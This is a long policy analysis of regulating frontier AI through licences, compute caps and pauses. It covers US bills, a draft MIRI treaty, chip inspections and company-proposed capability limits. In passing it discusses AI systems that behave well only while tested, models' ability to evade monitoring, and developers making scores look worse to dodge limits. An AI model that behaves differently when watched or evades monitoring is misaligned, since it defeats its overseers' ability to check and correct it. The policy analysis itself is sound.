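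The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says the bill provides for reports on new models, incident reporting and independent verification by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. PolicyRisk adds in a summary that the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

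The table runs roughly from the least coercive measure to the most.

| Law or bill | Main duty | What officials could stop |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | No release in advance |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration and disclosure | No release in advance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, with annual audits from 2028 | No release in advance |
| EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation and risk reduction | A model already on the market |
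| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Disclosure and audits | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Warner bill | Give officials the model before release | Release by a company that does not do so |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in government tests | Release by a company that does not take part |
| Senate draft | Design products to prevent catastrophe | Release of a model judged unsafe |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Get federal approval | Any unapproved deployment of advanced AI |

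Only the last two would let officials refuse a model in advance based on their judgment of its safety. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Does prior approval lower catastrophic risk?

There is no direct evidence on whether licensing AI developers works, because no country has run a licensing system for catastrophic AI risk long enough to study it. Drug approval is an encouraging precedent. In 1960 a company asked the FDA to approve the sedative thalidomide. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept refusing because she thought the safety data were poor. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed it. So a reviewer can prevent a disaster even without a test for the specific harm, as long as the applicant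 has to prove safety.

If developers must prove that an advanced AI system is safe before they can get a licence, and nobody can prove this, then licensing would amount to a pause. If officials must instead approve any system they cannot show to be dangerous, a system that behaves well during tests will pass even if it is dangerous.

Licensing can reduce risk even if its tests are imperfect. If developers submit 100 models, two of them dangerous, and the tests catch 60% of dangerous models but wrongly fail 10% of safe ones, the regulator stops an average of 1.2 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. As long as nobody else builds the models it stops, *r*, the share of the risk that the licence removes, is 0.6. If the tests were no better than chance and failed 10% of all models, *r* would be 0.1, the same as if the regulator rejected 10% of models by lottery.

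A licence could also make developers careless. If companies cut back on their own checks because they expected the regulator to catch mistakes, they might submit six dangerous models rather than two. On average, 2.4 of the six would get through, more than the two that would have reached the public without a licence. In this example, the licence starts to do harm once developers submit more than five dangerous models.

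Whether licensing meets the clarity requirement depends on the hazard. There is a reasonable case that a licence based on tests of hacking ability and refusal rates would reduce misuse. The case is much weaker for loss of control, since a system might behave well only while people are testing it. For both hazards, a national licence would not bind foreign developers.

### Can a licence produce the missing evidence?

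The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to have their models tested, but would not require the models to pass. According to CongressDocket, the Department of Energy would test models against sophisticated attacks, report the risks to developers and develop standards based on the results. It would also propose options for regulation. LegisTrack notes that Congress would receive empirical data, and that the programme would end after seven years unless renewed.

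This resembles the first stage of drug regulation, in which a company gets permission to run a trial before anyone knows whether the drug works. Supporters have to show only that officials will learn something useful without imposing an unacceptable burden, not that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The direct reduction in risk is probably modest, though some developers may fix problems that the tests reveal. The seven-year limit also keeps legislators' options open, because they can let the programme lapse or use its results to design a real licence.

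The bill classifies much of the testing, which may be sensible when the results describe new ways to attack a power grid. But outside researchers then could not check whether the tests were any good. If officials later use the results to justify stricter rules, they should publish at least a summary of their methods and error rates.

Even under an open programme, regulators would learn slowly about catastrophes. If they approved 50 models and none caused a disaster, they could be 95% confident only that the chance per model was below about 6%. That also assumes the next model would be like the first 50, which is doubtful when each is more capable than the last. Regulators would learn more about hacking ability, failed safeguards and near misses than about catastrophes.

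### Delay and entry barriers

Thalidomide shows the benefit of caution, but caution can also delay useful drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA first approved three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues against AI licensing and considers only the mistake of approving too slowly. Regulators do have an incentive to make that mistake, because people who die waiting for a drug rarely know whom to blame, unlike people harmed by one.

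The harm from delaying AI depends heavily on which step needs a licence. Suppose companies produce a new generation of models every six months and a review takes three. If only release needs approval, every model reaches the public three months late, but the delay does not grow. If a company must also wait for approval before it starts the next generation, each generation takes nine months instead of six, and progress slows by a third. Supporters may want that, but they would then have to defend a continuing slowdown as well as a safety check.

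Fixed expenses are hardest on small companies. The FRONTIER Act has revenue thresholds of $50 million and $5 billion. A $5 million safety case would use a tenth of a year's revenue at the lower threshold and a thousandth at the higher one. Licence fees, which a New York bill listed on LegiPlex provides for, would add to the burden. Large companies might therefore welcome complicated rules that keep rivals out. They could also influence the regulator by offering its staff better-paid jobs. A high threshold avoids most of these problems by exempting small developers, but it may miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build something dangerous.

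### Open-weight models and control over publication

Open-weight developers have a harder time getting a licence, even if the rules treat everyone alike. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can argue that its safeguards will hold and that it will watch for misuse. If anyone can download the model, somebody can remove the safeguards, so the developer has to show that the model would be safe without them. Warner's phrase about what a model "could be modified to" do would have the same effect. The stricter treatment reflects a real difference in risk, though not for every open model.

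Licensing also lets officials decide what people may publish. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the danger of retaliation is especially high for a product that can create expressive content. A company that needs a licence for its chatbot might soften the chatbot's answers about the government, a risk that aircraft certification doesn't raise. China's 2023 rules on generative AI combine control over products with control over speech. They require a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion and require output to uphold "core socialist values".

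American law might prevent the worst abuses of licensing but could also make it ineffective. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must be able to rule promptly. If judges decided that releasing a model's weights was protected speech, a regulator could not withhold permission until the developer proved the model safe. A licence covering a company's commercial service would probably be easier to defend in court than one covering research papers or downloadable code.

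### Would licensing powers keep expanding?

Carlsmith thinks domestic licensing concentrates power less than most other forms of collective restraint, because the regulator does not control the AI it judges and companies do not have to merge. Governments already approve and forbid new technologies, so he regards this power as largely "baked in" at the national level. He is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, but still fairly pessimistic about it.

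In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan worry less about the first licence than about the controls that would follow it. They argue that rivals can match the most advanced models within months, so a licence that covers only the leading companies would soon stop protecting against misuse. The government would then have to either abandon licensing or extend it, first to open-weight models and then to paid access to capable ones. Nuclear controls did not have to expand like this because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Other digital technologies with dangerous uses will follow AI, and each could bring similar demands for control.

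Carlsmith cites, for another purpose, an estimate that supports part of this argument. By that estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After four years, the same performance would need only a 64th as much, so a training run that once cost $1 billion in computing would cost about $16 million, even if chips got no cheaper. To keep covering the same capability, regulators would have to lower the licensing threshold until it reached many start-ups and some universities.

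That is a good reason to expect a licence to cover more developers over time. It is weaker evidence that officials would go on to control research papers, which would be a separate decision. Legislators could reserve such decisions for themselves, but *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would instead let the head of the new department define "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold.

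Recent events show that official control can grow without a licensing law. In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that future models might be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The administration backed away from this. Tech Policy Press reports that even after officials rewrote a draft order to forbid mandatory licensing, the White House adviser David Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory. Trump signed an order on 2 June that Sacks says "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

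Ten days later the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic found the order so hard to carry out that it shut down both models. It got the controls lifted only after private talks. One of the models, Fable, returned weeks later with tighter safeguards. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", with no public standard for what made a model too dangerous or safe enough.

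Kapoor and Narayanan could cite this as an example of the expansion they fear. But Londoño, who opposes licensing, thinks the informal system is in some ways worse than a formal one, which would at least require published reasons and allow appeals. The government may have had good grounds for its order, but it published no expert assessment, so nobody outside could tell whether the order met the clarity requirement.

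### Which designs do best?

Licensing best meets the clarity requirement when each condition depends on something testers can measure. For example, a regulator could require a model with strong hacking skills to refuse a set share of criminal requests, then repeat the test after release. Compulsory testing also does well on clarity, because it assumes only that better information will help. A licence that requires proof that a superintelligence would stay under control might remove a large share of the domestic risk, but only because no developer would qualify, so it should have to meet the standard for a pause.

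Disclosure and audits do best on net benefit because they delay little and give officials few ways to punish a critic. Using several licensed auditors also avoids giving one official a veto, though developers may choose the most lenient one. The FRONTIER Act includes conflict-of-interest rules to limit this. However, disclosure and audits may reveal a danger only after the model is already in use.

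A reasonable compromise is to require testing for only the most capable models and give officials a narrow power to refuse approval. They could refuse only if a published test found a specified dangerous capability without a working safeguard. They would have to decide by a deadline and defend any refusal in court, and the power would expire unless legislators renewed it. Testing would also have to cover models used only inside a company, or it would miss cases like the Medicare breach. Emergency shutdown powers could deal with some mistakes after release, but they would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. It is therefore reasonable to require stronger evidence of safety before a highly capable open-weight model is released.

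## Do compute caps and pauses pass the test?

A licensing authority has to judge whether a particular AI system is safe. A compute cap avoids that judgement by limiting how many operations anyone may use to train a system, whatever the system can do. A pause also avoids it until somebody has to decide when development may resume. Both rules are easier to state than a licensing standard, but a cap may stop working after a few years, and a pause may never end.

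### Why governments would aim at computing power

Advanced AI requires skilled people, data, algorithms and chips, and chips are the easiest of these to count. A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The largest data centres also use so much power that they are hard to hide.

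*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, relies on these facts. The team would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training them, so the draft limits the number of operations used in training instead. Such a cap will stop some large, harmless systems and miss any small, dangerous ones. To spare harmless projects, officials could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

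### A global cap in 2023 and a draft treaty in 2025

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI proposed a global compute cap in *Taking control*. Only a new multinational laboratory would have been allowed to train models with more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly the scale of ChatGPT. Companies training models between that limit and a lower one would have had to show that their systems were safe. Miotti also wanted an emergency off switch, with drills in which officials might have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Under the plan, most leading AI powers were to sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but they did not.

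The MIRI draft of November 2025 keeps the figure of 10²⁴ but does not start with a joint laboratory. Its limits are:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

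The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Running non-stop, that many chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Large data centres could stay in private hands, but inspectors would check them using cameras and power readings, and would rerun some of the declared work.

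Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected secret site within 24 hours. But under the draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China would have to approve each such inspection unanimously. Either country could therefore block a search of its own territory, where the other would most want to look.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret as soon as anyone produces it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

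Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, countries could sabotage a project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb it, which would risk war. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes violations easier to punish, but the limits are only a rough proxy for danger, so a company that exceeded them with a harmless model could be treated as if it had tried to build superintelligence.

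The treaty has no end date. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face strikes afterwards.

### How long would a cap keep working?

A fixed cap grows weaker every year if, as in the 2024 estimate that Carlsmith cites, better algorithms halve the computing power needed about every eight months. Suppose the leading developer stops, while a rogue developer with a fraction *s* of its computing power carries on. The rogue catches up when the requirement has fallen to that fraction, which takes

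*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*s*),

where *T* is the halving time. With 10% of the leader's computing power, the rogue needs about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. With 1%, it needs about 6.6 halvings, or 53 months. The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which makes a large difference:

| Rogue's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
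|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

How long the cap lasts therefore depends on how much computing power a cheat can hide. The MIRI team thinks that finding a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but it is unsure about 1,000. If the leader had been using a million H100s, those would be 10%, 1% and 0.1% of its total. A cap that inspectors could enforce down to 10,000 chips might last about three to eight years.

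Progress in algorithms may not stay steady. A pause would probably slow it, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, while AI systems that do research could speed it up. A single discovery can also bring a large gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. Another discovery of that size would shorten the wait for a rogue with 10% of the leader's computing power from 27 months to about four.

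The 2024 estimate may already be too slow. The MIRI draft uses nearly the same rate, a threefold fall each year, but takes it from the same study, so it isn't independent support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks that more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. If the halving time had dropped to four months, every wait in the middle column would be half as long.

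But catching up with the leader is not yet a catastrophe, because the leader's last model was presumably safe enough to leave in use. If a dangerous system would need ten times as much computing power as that model, a rogue with 10% would need another 2.2 years.

Officials could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but not indefinitely. After four halvings, or 32 months, a single H100 could do the work that now takes 16, and inspectors would have to track individual chips and eventually home computers. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips, but research is much harder to check. The Soviet Union was able to run a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against such weapons because the treaty had no effective inspections. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of controlling dangerous development through chips for at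 least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

### Are AI chips like uranium?

The comparison with uranium has some merit. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, which shows that countries will accept inspections of valuable technology. Chips are in one way easier to control than uranium, because they last only a few years and a country cut off from new ones would lose its stock.

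The MIRI draft also partly answers thedavidsj's objection that controlling chips means watching what people do with them. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let people use a chatbot but not train its successor. The inspectors would not have to read anyone's messages to enforce this.

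That answer works only while finished models are fairly harmless. If a finished model could invent better algorithms or attack a power grid, inspectors would need to know what people were asking it to do, and thedavidsj's objection would apply again. In 2025, the MIRI team judged that existing models did not obviously pose this problem, but admitted that monitoring their use might become impossible if models improved. Since then, OpenAI's Astra models have broken into a hardened test network, which weakens the comparison with uranium.

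Physics also fixes the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs, while the number of chips needed for a given AI system keeps falling. Nuclear controls can fail a few times without defeating their purpose. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, North Korea left it, and all four have the bomb, but most people still consider the treaty a success. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a chip treaty with four such failures would be useless.

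### When should a pause start, and what should it stop?

A government can pause development immediately or wait until tests show that a model is dangerous. The MIRI team argues for stopping early because nobody can tell which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments also have to control how people use it, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Miotti adds that tests cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

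Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous, and a 70% chance that tests would reveal the danger in time if it is. A pause triggered by the tests would prevent 70% of the danger and, if the tests raised no false alarms, would interrupt development only 7% of the time. An immediate pause would also cover the cases that the tests miss, but there is a 90% chance that it would delay models that were safe.

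The triggered pause meets the clarity requirement more easily, since officials have evidence of a specific danger before they coerce anyone. This advantage disappears if the tests are poor. If they caught only one dangerous model in ten, waiting for them to trigger a pause would leave 90% of the risk in place.

A trigger is also useless if the government is not ready to act on it. The MIRI draft allows 120 days just to find and gather the chips, so an unprepared government might start its pause four months late. Carlsmith favours "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to pause before deciding whether to use it. A register of large chip clusters would be a cheap first step and help with either kind of pause.

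The scope of a pause affects how long it has to last. Forbidding all work on advanced models would prevent safety researchers from studying the systems they need to make safe, but if they are allowed to continue, some of their discoveries will also make AI more capable. Carlsmith wants the rules to leave room for AI systems to do safety research, which would take a lot of computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would instead use the pause to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve the problem themselves. Carlsmith expects biological methods of doing this to take more than a decade, so a government that chose this plan would have to justify a much longer pause.

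### When should a pause end?

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would end only when most scientists agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and when the public clearly wanted it. The MIRI team suggests similar exit conditions, including a record of solving AI alignment problems over several years, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

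If a pause ends only when AI is proved safe, it could last forever. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets a written specification, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "will never take control away from people". The proof would also have to cover how people and other machines might respond to the system.

Experiments cannot make us certain either, because no safe trial can give a system a real chance to take over the world. Miotti wants developers to prove safety before starting any dangerous project, but concedes that experts do not know how to prove it.

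Other industries do not have to meet such a standard. Miotti cites American nuclear regulators, whose safety goal allows a reactor to raise nearby residents' cancer risk by up to 0.1%. An exit condition for AI could also be based on an acceptable level of risk, although nobody can yet calculate the risk well enough to apply such a condition.

Another possibility is to end the pause when a further year of delay would add more risk than it removed. This rule also needs estimates, but it can't keep a country in a pause that no longer does any good. Carlsmith would apply a standard to each new level of AI and adjust it if unapproved projects were catching up, because there is little point in holding careful developers to a perfect standard while careless ones overtake them.

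What happens when officials disagree also matters. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either could prolong them. Under a pause with an expiry date, development resumes unless officials agree to extend the pause. That protects people from endless restrictions, but a political deadlock could let a dangerous project restart.

### How sure must a country be that its rival will hold back?

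In Carlsmith's example of two rivals, each country prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but neither can be sure that the other will.

The chances of extinction in that example (50% if the first country wins, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes) can also show how much confidence a country needs. Suppose it values a future that it leads at 100, a future that its rival leads at 40, a shared future at 70 and extinction at zero. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of winning. The first country can then expect:

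| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 63 | 16 |
| It rushes | 50 | 33 |

Holding back is the better choice if the country is more than about 57% confident that its rival will do the same, so inspections do not have to be perfect to make a treaty worth keeping. But the more a government fears its rival's rule, the better the inspections have to be. If the country values a future led by its rival at only 20, and a shared future at 60, it needs about 84% confidence.

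Carlsmith adds that if both countries rush, the race may be more dangerous than either project alone. With the values in the table, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival rushed if such a race had more than about a 77% chance of causing extinction. Few forecasters think the danger is that high, so for most governments the choice depends on what they expect the rival to do.

### Limits that AI companies proposed in late 2026

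In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. One measure of this is perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Companies would adopt shared limits and wait to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

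OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits would therefore rise over time, much as in Carlsmith's preferred form of restraint.

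If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good text predictor with a tenth of the computing power, the new model is below the compute cap but still violates a limit on perplexity. However, a perplexity limit is harder to check, because inspectors can count chips from outside a company but would need access to the model to measure its perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the idea on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) but found three drawbacks. He pointed out that the measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model then practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing well.

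凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on text prediction would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond. They could make a model's score look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. They could also focus more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its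 ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

His objections also matter for governments. An agreement among companies is not state coercion, but a legislature could base a legal limit on the same measure. The share of the risk that the limit removes, *r*, could be negative if the limit pushed developers towards a riskier method. A limit based on several measures would be harder to evade, but companies and officials would have more to argue about.

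On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders. Those warnings are evidence that the hazard is real, but they provide little evidence on whether stopping five American companies would reduce it. A court order would also impose a pause without a legislative vote, so it would need a stronger justification on Kapoor and Narayanan's scale.

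### Which caps and pauses pass?

A cap in one country does not clearly lower the risk. In 2025 the MIRI team estimated that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In Carlsmith's example, letting the rival win raises the chance of extinction from 50% to 60%. To offset that increase, six months of extra safety research would have to lower the rival's risk by more than ten percentage points, and nobody knows whether it would. This conclusion would change if the country led by several years, or if export controls stopped its rivals from catching up. A legislature could also pass a cap that took effect only when other leading countries adopted the same one, which would avoid most of the danger of falling behind.

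An international cap with working inspections probably meets the clarity requirement for a few years. It covers the developers who would otherwise take over the work, and officials can check most compliance by counting chips. It meets the net benefit requirement only if the hazard is large enough. Suppose the cap averts 30% of the risk of extinction and adds half a percentage point of equally serious risk. On the narrow version of the requirement, it passes only if the original risk is above about 1.7%. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 3%, which is high enough, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, which is too low. The minimum would be higher on the wide version.

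This cap would fail the clarity requirement if the halving time had fallen to two or three months, if a country could hide a tenth of the leader's chips, or if someone found a way to train dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers. The cap would be easier to justify if inspectors could check how people used chips without reading their data. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that secure technology for this would take two to five years to develop.

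A short pause with a clear trigger, money for safety research and an expiry date is the easiest to justify. Officials would impose it only after a test had found a specified danger, researchers would have that system to study, and the losses would stop after a few months if the alarm proved false. One country could impose such a pause alone if it was shorter than its lead over its rivals, so the United States might manage about six months. A longer pause would need those rivals to join. The case for a short pause depends on the tests giving enough warning and on researchers learning something useful during the pause. If dangerous systems usually behaved well in tests, the trigger would come too late, and the case for stopping earlier would be much stronger.

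An indefinite ban does not pass the test on present evidence. If every country obeyed, it would remove nearly all the risk at first. But the ban would weaken as algorithms improved, and governments could keep up only by policing research and ever smaller numbers of chips. The loss of liberty and the danger of abuse would therefore grow as the ban became less reliable. If the ban could end only once AI was proven safe, it could also continue long after another year of delay had stopped being worthwhile.

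This would change if there were strong evidence that a superintelligence would very probably kill everyone and that further safety research was not reducing that risk. A shorter pause would then only postpone the catastrophe, and even an unreliable ban might be worth its dangers. The ban would also be easier to defend if algorithms stopped improving, since officials could then enforce it for decades by watching large data centres and would have little reason to restrict what researchers publish.
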